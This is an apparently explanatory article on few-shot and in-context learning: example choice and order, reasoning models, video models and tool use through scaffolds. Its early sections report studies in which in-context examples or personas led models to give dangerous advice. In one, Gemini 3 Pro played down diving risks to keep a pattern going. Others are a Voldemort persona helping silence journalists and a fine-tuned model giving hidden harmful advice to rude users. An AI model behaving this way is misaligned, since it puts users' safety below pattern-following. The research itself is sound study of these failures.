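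The researchers also tried insecure code, which had failed with GPT-4o. With 64 examples, none of the four models they tested gave a misaligned answer. When asked for help with a hangover, Qwen3 Max wrote a Python program. Afonin and colleagues suggest that a context full of code is too unlike an ordinary question for the bad behaviour to carry over. That could explain the earlier failure with GPT-4o, but they did not test that model with bad advice or misconceptions, so GPT-4o may just be more resistant.

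### Why wrong trivia answers lead to bad advice

Afonin and colleagues propose that post-training gives a model two aims, answering safely and continuing the pattern in its context, which can conflict. They base this partly on the reasoning that models wrote before misaligned answers. In 264 samples, 67% contained a word like "harm", "dangerous" or "reckless", so the reasoning often identified the danger. One question came from a novice planning to try scuba equipment alone in the ocean. Gemini 3 Pro reasoned that a safety warning would break the pattern of incorrect answers, and replied that nothing bad would happen. In another run with the same question, it decided to put safety first and listed the ways the diver could die.

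To test the idea, the researchers added an instruction at the start of the prompt, either "Prioritize Safety" or "Prioritize adhering to context". The examples were the harmless misconceptions, and the table shows the percentage of misaligned answers:

| Model | No added instruction | Safety first | Context first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.2 | 1.2 | 41.2 |
| Grok 4 | 7.7 | 4.1 | 7.3 |
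| Kimi K2 Thinking | 3.8 | 0.0 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | 3.4 | 0.0 | 15.1 |

The results mostly match the prediction, except that Grok 4 did not get worse when told to put the context first. They show that safe answers remain available and that two words can bring most of them back. They are weaker evidence about the cause. Telling a model to adhere to the context is practically telling it to answer like the examples, so some of the increase comes from the model following that instruction. A model that had taken on a reckless character would probably also become more careful if told to put safety first.

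The layout of the prompts may have contributed too. All the examples were in one user message, under the labels "Prompt" and "Response", which makes the message look like a text to complete. In the diving case, Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning described the user as testing the model's ability to endorse misinformation. Models may therefore have given some of the bad answers because the user seemed to want them. Afonin and colleagues did not test prompts in which the bad example answers appear as the model's own earlier turns in a conversation.

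Pattern-following can't be the whole explanation, however, because some kinds of wrong answer had far more effect than others. Gemini 3 Pro gave misaligned answers 3.1% of the time with logical falsehoods, such as the claim about positive numbers, and 32.6% of the time with conspiracy theories. Grok 4's rate was zero with logical falsehoods and 12.7% with conspiracy theories, and the other two models tested also had higher rates with conspiracy theories. A model that was merely continuing a run of wrong answers should have responded about equally to both. Conspiracy theories more likely had a greater effect because they suggest a speaker who might also give reckless advice, whereas hardly anyone denies that positive numbers are positive. The researchers treat this comparison as tentative because the categories overlap.

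On this view, a trait spreads because training has tied it to other traits, so examples of one bring out the others. *Story Imprinting* (2026) tests this with ties the researchers created themselves. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1 Base on short stories about people giving advice. The adviser was helpful and polite in one set of stories and dismissive in the other. Each type had an odd habit. When another character told them not to do something, the helpful advisers started talking about bees and the dismissive ones about crows. The researchers also ran versions with the animals swapped, in case one habit was easier to learn.

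They then evoked a character with a description and example dialogues in the context. One prompt was the set of assistant conversations that Askell and colleagues wrote in 2021. The other introduced Fred, an irritable friend who would rather watch television than answer questions. When a user told the model not to do something, the assistant tended to show the helpful advisers' habit and Fred the dismissive advisers' habit. The model had learned the connection between manner and animal in fine-tuning, so the prompt only had to evoke the manner.

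The habits carried over much less when the stories made up only part of a more varied training text. The prompts began with a written description of the character, so we can't separate the effect of the example dialogues from that of the description.

A harmful trait tied to a character in this way can stay hidden. In another experiment in *Story Imprinting*, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories. In 100 of them, a helpful adviser began giving subtly harmful advice after an insult. The model's ordinary assistant character then gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. That experiment did not use examples in the context, but together with the one about Fred, it suggests that a few examples of a pleasant manner could evoke a character with faults that none of the examples show.

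### Speaking as Voldemort and acting like him

When examples evoke a whole character, the model's weights stay the same, so they can't show whether the model has changed or is playing a part. But researchers can measure how much of the model's behaviour the character controls, and whether the character persists when challenged.

Berczi, Kim and colleagues designed *Personascope* to measure this with two scores from 0 to 1. Persona-adoption depth is high if the model claims to be the character and continues to do so when a user asks it to step out of the role. Value drift is high if the model becomes more willing to help with harmful requests and gives worse answers to moral questions. Both scores come from a panel of 30 tests, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The table compares four ways of turning GPT-4.1 into Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books:

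| Method | Persona-adoption depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 examples in the context | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning, active only when the prompt contains certain tags | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| System prompt | 0.99 | 0.64 |

All four versions introduced themselves as Voldemort. But when a user asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version made with examples stopped speaking as Voldemort and refused. The version made with a system prompt explained, in Voldemort's voice, how to turn the public against them.

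The wording of the system prompt accounts for much of this difference in conduct. The original prompt told the model to speak in Voldemort's voice and answer every question in character. A bare "You are Lord Voldemort" still produced a depth of 0.85, but a value drift of only 0.18. Four prompts that included an instruction to stay in character produced a drift of 0.56 to 0.66. Most of the bad conduct depended on that instruction, which looks more like obedience than a change of values.

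Value drift measures only movement towards harm, so GPT-4.1 could speak convincingly as Marie Curie and still score close to zero. A persona can also be unfriendly or eccentric without drifting. *Personascope* includes a strange persona called Spiral, which a short seed text can bring out in GPT-4o. Spiral had a depth of 0.81 but refused all 40 harmful requests in the test.

In every configuration that Berczi and colleagues tested, models whose values drifted substantially also strongly claimed to be the character. This doesn't show that a model must adopt an identity before its behaviour gets worse, because all the configurations were designed to produce a particular persona. Afonin and colleagues got bad advice from models without assigning them a persona.

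*Personascope* claims that two sentences of system prompt can instil a persona as deeply as fine-tuning does. A commenter on the post was sceptical and cited the paper that introduced Open Character Training, a more thorough way of training a character into a model. The commenter said it shows that proper fine-tuning can hold up much better than prompting when users try to break the character. The commenter also wondered whether the result depended on model size, since a model with 70 billion weights may follow a system prompt much better than one with 8 billion.

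Berczi and colleagues found that the depth scores hardly changed with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge and remained high when they reworded the system prompt. Neither check resolves the objection, which is about the fine-tuning they chose for the comparison. They fine-tuned only GPT-4.1, and only as Voldemort and Stalin, so the result covers one model and one style of training. Rephrasing a test could also change its score a great deal. When the researchers replaced a leading question with an open one, the score for whether the fine-tuned Voldemort would justify knowing about modern things fell from 0.94 to 0.55.

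### What the model represents as true

A character also has beliefs, which a model can assert without representing them as true. To look for this difference, Sturgeon and colleagues trained a truth probe, a simple classifier that learns to tell true statements from false ones using the internal vectors the model computes for them. They trained it on 800 statements of each kind, then scaled its output so that 0 was the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones.

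The key statements were false, but one of the study's historical personas would have believed them. Charles Darwin, for example, would have accepted that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether. For comparison, the researchers used false statements that Darwin would have rejected, such as that the Sun orbits the Earth. A model that only plays Darwin should assert the first kind while still representing both kinds as false.

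The researchers also tested how firmly models held to such claims. They put a false claim in the model's mouth and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The table shows the results for three ways of fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B:

| Training | Shift towards "true" | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
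| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad advice, producing emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The model trained on 300 answers spoke as the persona 98% of the time but usually gave up the persona's false beliefs when challenged, often while staying in the role. Sturgeon and colleagues reproduce a dialogue in which the model, speaking as Darwin, asserts that the aether exists and then retreats with "I confess I am no physicist". The same model defended true statements 65% of the time when the persona would have accepted them, so it was not simply giving way to any challenge.

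Open Character Training instilled the persona more deeply. It first trains the model to prefer answers that fit a short written description of the character, then trains it on the character's descriptions of itself. The gap between the first two rows shows that how deep a persona goes depends heavily on the kind of fine-tuning, which supports part of the commenter's objection.

The emergent-misalignment row is not strictly comparable with the others because its statements were about different subjects. The shift of 0.28 is for the most affected statements, which deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible. That model also defended false claims on harmless subjects, so training had made it more likely to defend claims in general. Still, it defended misaligned falsehoods more often than ordinary truths (56% against 35%), while the original model defended ordinary truths more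 often.

Sturgeon and colleagues report that personas made with examples cause little internal change, but their evidence is less clear than for the other methods. Even 32 biographical facts evoked the persona only about half the time. With those facts, Llama's answers to open-ended questions scored 30 out of 100 for being in character, compared with 59 for a system prompt and 87 for fine-tuning on 300 answers. The internal change could therefore have been small partly because the examples did not fully produce the persona. The system prompt produced it more reliably, so it is a better test, and it also left the model's representation of truth largely unchanged.

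The examples had one measurable internal effect. They lowered the probe's scores for all kinds of statements, but less for the persona's false beliefs than for other falsehoods. At one layer of Llama, this gap was 0.88 in the probe's raw units with facts about the persona, 0.67 with facts taken at random from the other personas, and 0.33 with neutral encyclopedia facts. Most of the effect in Llama therefore had little to do with the particular person. In a smaller model, Qwen 3 8B, only facts about the right person produced a positive gap.

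Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that a truth probe may also pick up how plausible or familiar a statement is. But they found some connection between the probe's scores and behaviour. The model trained on 300 answers defended about 7% of the claims that scored well below average on the probe and 27% of those that scored well above average.

Nobody has yet run these tests on emergent misalignment produced by examples alone. Sturgeon and colleagues' misaligned models had all been fine-tuned, so the shift of 0.28 may not occur in a model that has only read 16 bad answers. The reasoning that Afonin and colleagues collected points against such a shift, because a model that notes the danger of a dive and then plays it down to keep a pattern going has not come to represent the dive as safe.

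### How long a persona lasts

A persona can also fade during a conversation, even if the text that set it up remains in the context. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (*Persistent Personas?*, 2025) used a system prompt to assign eight fictional characters to seven models, then held conversations of more than 100 rounds. In some conversations the user interviewed the character, and in others the user asked for practical help, such as a shortbread recipe or a travel plan. The researchers cut each conversation off at ten points, from the beginning to the end, and added test questions at each point.

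The models gradually drifted back to their default behaviour. By the last round, the number of word patterns that distinguished a persona's answers from the same model's ordinary answers had fallen by 41%. Scores for the character's knowledge, style and consistency also fell, faster in the practical conversations than in the interviews. Larger models drifted less. The longest conversations took up less than three quarters of the context window, so the models had not run out of room.

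Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing conversation dilutes the persona description. The model's own replies may add to this, because each one becomes an example for the next. Interview replies keep expressing the persona, but a shortbread recipe expresses very little of it, and after dozens of such replies most of the context consists of ordinary assistant answers. This would explain why the interviews slowed the drift, although the study did not test it directly.

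As the personas faded, some of their bad behaviour faded too. At the start, models with a persona were more likely than the same models without one to comply with harmful requests, but the difference shrank as the conversation went on. Gemma 3 27B, playing the vampire Lestat, at first answered a question about the most painful way to kill someone but refused after 102 rounds of interview. Detecting both the initial danger and the later change required testing the model early and late in the conversation.

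These personas came from written descriptions, and no comparable study has followed personas made with examples for as long. Personas made with examples might fade faster, since in *Personascope* GPT-4.1 held its character less firmly with examples than with a system prompt. But if a model's own replies act as further examples, a persona that lasts through the first few rounds could reinforce itself, at least while the user keeps talking to the character.

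## Which examples work, and when do examples do harm?

Examples work best when they call for the same kind of solution as the question and vary in other respects. Badly chosen examples can make a model perform worse than it would with none. In 2025, even closely matched examples lowered the scores of several models trained to reason, although it is unclear whether this still happens with the strongest models.

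### Order and balance

Small changes to early few-shot prompts could greatly change a model's accuracy. In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Zhao, Wallace and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3 four demonstrations and had it label film reviews as positive or negative. Reordering the demonstrations could move its accuracy from 54.3%, close to chance, to 93.4%. The model tended to predict the label that was most common in the demonstrations and the one that came last. A prompt that ended with several positive reviews could therefore bias the next answer towards "positive", regardless of the new review's content.

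The researchers measured this bias and corrected for it. They replaced the review with a meaningless input such as "N/A" and recorded the probability of each label. Suppose the model gives "positive" 0.7 and "negative" 0.3 for "N/A", then 0.6 and 0.4 for a real review. Dividing the review's probabilities by those for "N/A" gives 0.86 and 1.33, or 39% and 61% after rescaling, so the answer changes from "positive" to "negative". This correction, called calibration, raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

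Lu, Bartolo and colleagues reported in 2022 that the order of examples in a prompt mattered for models of every size they tried, and that a good order for one model could be a bad one for another.

These figures come from older base models choosing between a few fixed labels, and they exaggerate how much a current assistant would change its answers. But order still affected accuracy in a newer model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, when Agarwal and colleagues shuffled 50 worked mathematics problems in its context for *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024). An order that worked well for one branch of mathematics could do poorly in another.

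### Similar in what way?

With a large stock of solved examples, software can pick the ones most similar to each new question. The result depends on what counts as similar. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge*, tested this in a difficult setting, where the examples came from a different kind of problem than the question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on a set of logic puzzles when the examples came from ProntoQA, a set of artificial problems in chained deduction:

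| Model | No examples | Chosen by shared words | Chosen by similar meaning | Reranked by how informative they are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.3 | 36.7 | 58.3 | 63.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.0 | 64.0 | 78.7 | 75.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.7 | 84.0 | 88.0 | 87.0 |

Choosing examples that shared words with the question lowered the smallest model's score by almost 20 points, while choosing examples from the same source by another method raised it by seven. When the datasets swapped roles, with logic puzzles as the examples and ProntoQA as the test, choosing by shared words lowered the smallest model's score from 93.0 to 65.4. The largest model gained from all three methods in the table. Liu and colleagues think that surface differences distract small models, whereas larger ones can recognise a shared pattern of reasoning.

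One paper describes a threshold of model size above which examples from other fields reliably help. The evidence for a sharp threshold is weak, because the 12B model gains in some of the paper's comparisons and is unstable in others. The benefit also depends on how well the model performs without examples. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 27B model already scored about 93% without examples, and no choice of examples changed that by more than half a point.

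Yan, Li and colleagues (*Towards Effective In-context Cross-domain Knowledge Transfer via Domain-invariant-neurons-based Retrieval*, 2026) measured similarity inside the model instead. They looked for entries in its internal vectors that behaved alike in both fields, and used them to match two examples to each question. Most models gained only about half a point to two points on average. A rival method, which adds explanations written by a language model, lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on ProntoQA from 88.8 to 81.0, so more elaborate examples are not necessarily better.

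The most similar examples may also be nearly identical to each other, which wastes space. Yan and colleagues avoid this with a standard formula that gives each candidate the score

λ × (similarity to the question) − (1 − λ) × (greatest similarity to an example already chosen)

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much similarity to the question counts relative to variety. When λ is 0.5, a candidate with a similarity of 0.9 to the question and 0.95 to an example already chosen scores −0.025. A candidate with a similarity of 0.8 to the question and 0.2 to the chosen example scores 0.3, so the software picks it even though it is slightly less like the question.

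Variety matters most when the examples have to cover different situations, as with the safety example that Lin and colleagues added to their assistant prompt.

### Copying an accident

A model has no sure way to tell which features of its examples are intentional. Consider this prompt:

```
Summarise each customer's message.
My parcel arrived with a cracked lid. -> Unfortunately, the lid was cracked.
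The jumper is a size too small. -> Unfortunately, the jumper is small.
I waited three weeks for the kettle. -> Unfortunately, the kettle was late.
I love the lamp, and it came two days early! ->
```

Suppose a prompt contains three customer complaints, each with a five-word summary that begins with "Unfortunately", followed by a message from a happy customer whose lamp came early. The writer probably chose three complaints by chance, but "Unfortunately, the lamp was early" fits the pattern. A strong model may drop "Unfortunately" because the last customer is happy, yet still keep to five words and leave out the customer's compliment. Adding a happy message with a longer summary to the examples would break both patterns, as would an instruction that summaries can be any length and should reflect the customer's mood.

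Even the layout of a prompt can have this effect. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues changed only details such as spacing and punctuation in few-shot prompts and found that the accuracy of Llama 2 13B differed by up to 76 percentage points. That was an extreme case with an older model, but Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers its current models, still warns about a milder version of the problem. It recommends varying the examples enough that Claude doesn't pick up unintended patterns, and putting tags around them to separate them from the instructions. It adds that removing Markdown, a simple formatting code, from a prompt can reduce the amount of Markdown in the answer.

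### How steady are current models?

Differences between prompts are only meaningful if they exceed the variation a model shows anyway. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured that variation in 18 recent models with questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The benchmark has 136 families, each with four questions that test the same skill but differ in details such as names, clause order or image layout. Each model answered every question six times, without demonstrations.

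The five best models gave the right answer 96–98% of the time on a single attempt. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would answer every question in a family correctly four times, which takes 16 correct answers. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts but 29.4 points behind on whole families.

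Small error rates add up over 16 answers. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were independent, its 97.8% accuracy on single attempts would mean getting all 16 answers right only about 70% of the time. It did much better because its errors clustered on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong all six times, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right.

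A small change to a question could greatly affect how often models got it wrong. In one family, made up of four versions of a spatial reasoning question, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, which got 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts. The other three versions together got only 11 wrong answers. When one of the 12 best models made any errors in a family, they were usually all on one version.

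These figures overstate how unsteady models are on ordinary easy questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Images also account for much of the problem. The nine best models got every question in a family right 83–97% of the time when the questions contained only text, compared with 64–89% when they included images.

The study used no examples in its prompts, so it does not show how much current models depend on which examples they are given or in what order. But it does show that chance and small changes in wording can distort a single comparison between a prompt with examples and one without. Running both prompts several times, with several versions of the question, helps separate these effects from the effect of the examples.

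### Hundreds of examples

Longer context windows let users give a model hundreds or thousands of demonstrations, which is known as many-shot learning. The Decoder's *Hundreds of examples in prompts can significantly boost LLM performance, study finds* reported that Agarwal and colleagues at Google DeepMind found large gains over few-shot prompts on a wide range of tasks. With enough examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro could also overcome expectations it had learned in training, such as what a label normally means.

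Writing hundreds of worked solutions by hand takes a long time, so Agarwal and colleagues tried two substitutes. In the first, the model wrote the solutions, and they kept those with correct final answers. In the second, the prompt included only the problems, without solutions. Both often worked well, especially on reasoning tasks. Since unsolved problems can't demonstrate a method, the success of the second suggests that part of the benefit came from showing the model what kind of problem to expect.

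Extra examples help most when each adds information the others lack. This would explain why Llama 3.1 8B benefited from far more examples when sorting bank customers' questions than when imitating an assistant's manner.

Long contexts can also reduce accuracy, because a model may fail to use information that fits well within its context window. *NoLiMa*, a benchmark from early 2025, tests whether models can find a fact in a long text when the question shares hardly any words with it. GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, a quarter of its maximum. Newer models handle long texts better, so models of late 2026 may still fail in the same way, but this figure is not an estimate of how often. The benchmark also tests retrieval of a single fact, whereas a model learning a rule from many examples can miss a few of them without harm.

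For the same reason, the position of material in a long prompt matters. Anthropic advises putting documents of 20,000 tokens or more near the top, above the instructions, the examples and the question.

### Examples and models trained to reason

When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it reported that few-shot prompts consistently made the model perform worse. It advised users to describe the problem directly and specify the format of the answer. This was surprising because including worked solutions in the prompt had been a standard way to improve reasoning since 2022.

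One possible explanation was that the usual worked solutions had been written for weaker models. R1 and similar models reason at length, trying ideas and correcting mistakes, and a short textbook solution might lead them to reason less. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Harm to Help* by using R1's own reasoning as the demonstrations. For each question, software retrieved the most closely related problems from a collection of 114,000. The researchers tested five open models with up to 32 billion weights, two of which had been trained on R1's reasoning.

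The demonstrations lowered accuracy in every model. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American school students, one demonstration reduced accuracy by about 6–16%, and three reduced it by up to 35%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the losses were 1–5% with one demonstration and 4–8% with three. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the smaller losses there amount to a couple of questions, but chance is unlikely to explain why accuracy fell consistently across models and benchmarks.

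Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the harm. One is that the models failed to apply a useful method from the demonstration to the new question. In one case, people had to be seated so that nobody had neighbours on both sides, which rules out three occupied chairs in a row. The demonstration handled a restriction on pairs by listing every forbidden one. The model should have made a list too, but instead it solved a problem in which no two people could sit next to each other.

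The other proposed reason is that models copy steps from a problem that merely looks similar. The main illustration of this is less convincing than it seems, because the model's conclusion was correct. The question asks about numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The model concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each add up to 18, apparently because the demonstration contained a similar step. It may have copied the step without justifying it, but the step is valid because the eight digits add up to 36 and the rule for divisibility by 11 then allows only an equal split.

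A further experiment gives more direct support to the idea of copying. The researchers let a model reason with the demonstration in its context, then removed the demonstration before the model wrote its final answer. This recovered some, but not all, of the lost accuracy. Length may account for some of the remaining harm. R1's reasoning often runs to thousands of tokens, so three demonstrations make the context much longer, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of copying.

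The researchers then built a method that keeps the useful part of a demonstration. The model compares the demonstration's question with the new one, writes down which strategies should transfer, and solves the new problem using only those notes. Compared with answering directly, this raised GPT-4.1's score on AIME 2025 from 34% to 48% and o1-mini's by 2.7 points. GPT-4.1 isn't a reasoning model, and the extra stages give it more opportunity to work through the problem, so some of its improvement may not come from the demonstration.

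We don't yet know whether ordinary demonstrations still harm the strongest models. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tested GPT-6.1 Terra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.7 Plus on invented networks of fruit names, asking them to name the fruit two steps to the right. All three benefited substantially from demonstrations, and GPT-6.1 Terra got more than 80% right with 32 of them. But the models ran with reasoning off or set to low, and could use only 16 tokens per answer. The results show that current models can still learn from demonstrations, but not how demonstrations affect a long chain of reasoning.

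The laboratories' own advice has changed over time and does not fully agree:

- OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, written for o3 and o4-mini and now filed under older products, recommends trying a prompt without examples first. If the output has complex requirements, a few examples may help, but examples that don't match the instructions can produce poor results.
- OpenAI's *Prompt engineering*, from the time of GPT-5.5, recommends examples with a diverse range of inputs. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* offers no advice on few-shot examples, and its sample prompts consist of instructions.
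- Anthropic used to suggest three to five examples and told users that "More examples = better performance". Its current guide asks for "a few well-crafted examples" and states that they work with reasoning switched on, provided that each gives a problem, a method and the expected answer.
- Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples* recommends specific and varied examples, always together with clear instructions.

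This advice comes without measurements, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment, although the companies can see how their models behave with many prompts. The advice is compatible with Wang and colleagues' results if examples serve different purposes. A sample answer is a good way to show a format or tone, which a model can't work out by reasoning for longer. A full worked solution to a hard problem is riskier, because a capable model may have a better approach of its own.

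### The same pattern in video models

Few-shot learning extends beyond models that produce text. Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026), in *Video models are in-context learners*, tested two video generators, Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 and ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, without changing their weights. They invented a way of scrambling colours so that at least one task could not have appeared in the models' training data. Each point in an image has a red, a green and a blue value from 0 to 255. The new red is 255 minus the old blue, green stays the same, and the new blue is the old red plus 128, minus 256 if that sum is over 255. A point with red 200, green 50 and blue 30 becomes red 225, green 50 and blue 72.

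Although the prompt always stated this rule in words, Omni's error without examples was about as large as if it had returned the image unchanged. The researchers tried 32 ways of arranging the prompt for still images, such as placing the examples side by side or one after another. Adding one example reduced the error in 31 of the 32 arrangements, and four examples gave a lower error than a single example in 28. With moving images, four examples did better than a single example in only 20 of 32 arrangements.

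An example that showed only the scrambled image helped nearly as much as one that paired it with the original. Without the original, the example couldn't show how the old colours map to the new ones. Much of the benefit must therefore have come from seeing what the result should look like. Experiments with random labels had suggested the same for language models in 2022.

On eight more familiar tasks, the number of useful examples depended on what information Omni lacked. When it had to mark the joints of a moving person, it mainly lacked information about how the markers should look, and one example brought most of the improvement. When it had to simulate a grid of cells that change by a fixed rule, its errors fell more gradually as the number of examples grew.

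Adding examples sometimes helped at first and then made results worse. In a test where a ball rolls past obstacles into one of three containers, errors were lowest with two or three examples. On the grid simulation, Seedance got worse after the first example. The models sometimes blended scenes from different examples, which resembles the copying that Wang and colleagues describe. Some layouts packed all the examples into one frame of fixed size, so each added example left fewer pixels for the question.

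Demonstrations also made repeated attempts more valuable. On the colour task, with more examples in the prompt, the lowest error across attempts fell faster as the model made more attempts. This is a best case, because the researchers picked the best attempt by comparing them all with the correct answer, which a user wouldn't have.

Two companies developed these models independently, so the results are good evidence that few-shot learning isn't limited to text or to one company's training. Both models also take text, so the results don't show whether a model trained only on video would learn from examples, or by what mechanism, and Hochlehnert and colleagues leave both questions open. Even with examples, neither model matched systems built specifically for these tasks.

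## Why can one model work with many different sets of tools?

A language model can work with many different sets of tools because it uses every tool through text. The scaffold puts a written description of each tool into the context, the model writes a request in an agreed format, and the scaffold carries out the request. Switching to a new set of tools therefore requires changing only the context. How well the model uses an unfamiliar tool depends on its post-training, the quality of the description and often whether the context includes examples of the tool in use.

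### Actions as text

In classical reinforcement learning, engineers fix the set of possible actions when they build the policy. A network that plays video games might have 18 outputs, one for each combination of nine joystick positions with the button pressed or not. Given the current screen s, the network with weights w computes π(a | s; w), the probability of each action a. To add a 19th action, engineers have to add another output and train its weights. The network can't fill in a spreadsheet because none of its outputs stands for typing in a cell.

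A language model also has a fixed set of outputs, the tokens in its vocabulary. But it acts through strings of tokens, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different strings of 20 tokens. The model assigns a probability to each of these strings, and any of them could serve as a command if some software responds to it. The list of available actions is therefore in the context and the scaffold, where a developer can change it in minutes, rather than in the structure of the network.

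### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a user asks, "Do I need a coat in San Francisco today?" The weights can't contain today's weather, but the scaffold has a weather tool. Its description, simplified from one in the documentation of LiteLLM, a library for calling models from different companies, might look like this:

```
name: get_weather
description: Get the current weather for a location
input:
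  location (text, required): city and state, e.g. San Francisco, CA
```

The call then takes five steps:

1. The scaffold puts the description into the context, along with the user's question.
2. The model writes `{"tool": "get_weather", "location": "San Francisco, CA"}`, one token at a time like any other text, and stops. At this point nothing has happened outside the model.
3. The scaffold recognises the request by its format, checks that it includes a location, and runs an ordinary function that contacts a weather service.
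4. The service returns a temperature of 11 °C and fog, and the scaffold adds this result to the context as text.
5. The model runs again on the longer context and writes, "Yes, it's 11 °C and foggy."

In the notation used earlier, the model draws its request y₁ from P(y | c, x; w), where c includes the description and x is the question. It then draws its answer y₂ from P(y | c, x, y₁, r; w), where r is the result of the request. The weights w are the same both times. An agent repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has finished the task, which can take dozens of calls.

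Now suppose that the developer removes the weather tool and adds one that searches a shop's database:

```
name: find_orders
description: Look up a customer's orders
input:
  customer_id (text, required): e.g. USR-12345
  status (optional): pending, shipped or delivered
```

When an employee asks whether anything is on its way to customer USR-20417, the model writes `{"tool": "find_orders", "customer_id": "USR-20417", "status": "shipped"}`. The scaffold queries the database and adds the matching orders to the context, and the model uses them to answer the employee.

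The description, the function that the scaffold runs and the content of the result changed, but the weights, the format of a request and the loop stayed the same. The developer had to change the description to inform the model that it could look up orders, and the function so that the scaffold could carry out the model's requests.

### From demonstrations to descriptions

A base model would not reliably go through these steps, because nothing prompts it to stop after a request and wait for a result. In 2022, Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced ReAct, which demonstrates the procedure by including a few solved tasks in the prompt. In these tasks, short passages of reasoning alternate with actions and their results. For a question about an author's home town, a demonstration might contain the thought that the first step is to find the author's birthplace, then a search for the author, then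 the text that the search returned. The model continues this pattern, so it reasons and acts in turn. In 2025, Gupta, Singh and colleagues, in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents*, still called ReAct the predominant approach to building agents.

Demonstrations become impractical when there are many tools, because someone has to write them for combinations of tools as well as single ones. Hsieh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Tool Documentation Enables Zero-Shot Tool-Usage with Large Language Models*, tested whether documentation for each tool could replace demonstrations. On three existing benchmarks with 7 to 20 tools each, gpt-3.5-turbo did about as well with documentation alone as with documentation and up to 16 demonstrations. On questions about pairs of images, it scored 63.4% with documentation alone and zero with neither, because without either it had no information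 on how to call the image tools.

For a harder test, the researchers took 200 commands from Google's cloud service and renamed them, so that no model could have seen the new names in training. A command that created a virtual machine, for example, now used the word "make" instead of "create" and began with an invented name. The 50 test questions each required at least two commands. The table shows average F1 scores, which give partial credit, on a scale from 0 to 1:

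| In the context | text-davinci-002 | gpt-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Demonstrations only (best result) | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Documentation only | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Both | 0.35 | 0.42–0.44 |

Demonstrations did poorly mainly because a handful of them can't cover 200 commands. In one case, the model had seen demonstrations of copying data but none that set the port, a number that identifies a network connection. It wrote `-P`, which works in a common Linux command, but this tool required `--port`. With the documentation in its context, the model used the correct option.

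This is good evidence that models can learn a new tool's vocabulary from its manual. It is weaker evidence that they can learn an entirely new kind of tool, because the renamed commands worked just like Google's, which the models may have known from training. A score of 0.45 is also far too low for practical use.

Developers then began to train models directly for tool use. Hsieh and colleagues mention several projects from 2023 that used strong models such as GPT-4 to generate large sets of instructions with matching tool calls, then fine-tuned other models on them. In June 2023, OpenAI released versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fine-tuned to recognise when a request needed a function and to write the call in a set format. Users could give these models a description of a function without including demonstrations.

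Since tool descriptions are only text, standards for sharing them soon followed. In November 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside systems. A company that wants agents to use its software runs an MCP server, a program that lists the available tools and carries out calls to them. Any scaffold that follows the protocol can fetch the list and put it into a model's context. With a shared standard, connecting 10 applications to 20 services takes 30 pieces of software, one for each application and each service, instead of as many as 200, one for each pair.

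Skill files, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, supply procedures in a similar way. A skill is a folder containing written instructions, such as how a company lays out its quarterly report, and sometimes scripts or sample documents. The context initially contains only the skill's name and a short description, and the model opens the full instructions if it needs them for a task. For a quarterly report, the model might use a database tool to retrieve the sales figures and follow a skill's instructions on which figures to include and in what order.

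### What comes from training and what from examples

A current model's ability to use an unfamiliar tool probably comes mostly from post-training, because reading a tool's description is closer to following an instruction than to learning from demonstrations. A model trained on many different tool calls can learn what all tools have in common, such as when to call one, how to fill in the fields and when to stop and wait. The description then only needs to give the details specific to the new tool.

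Training on tool calls isn't strictly necessary, though. Both models in Hsieh and colleagues' command test came out before OpenAI's function-calling versions, but they made considerable use of the documentation. Hsieh and colleagues varied only the context, so their results can't separate the effects of different kinds of training. To measure how much training and context each contribute, researchers would need to train one base model with and without tool calls, then test each version with descriptions, demonstrations, both and neither.

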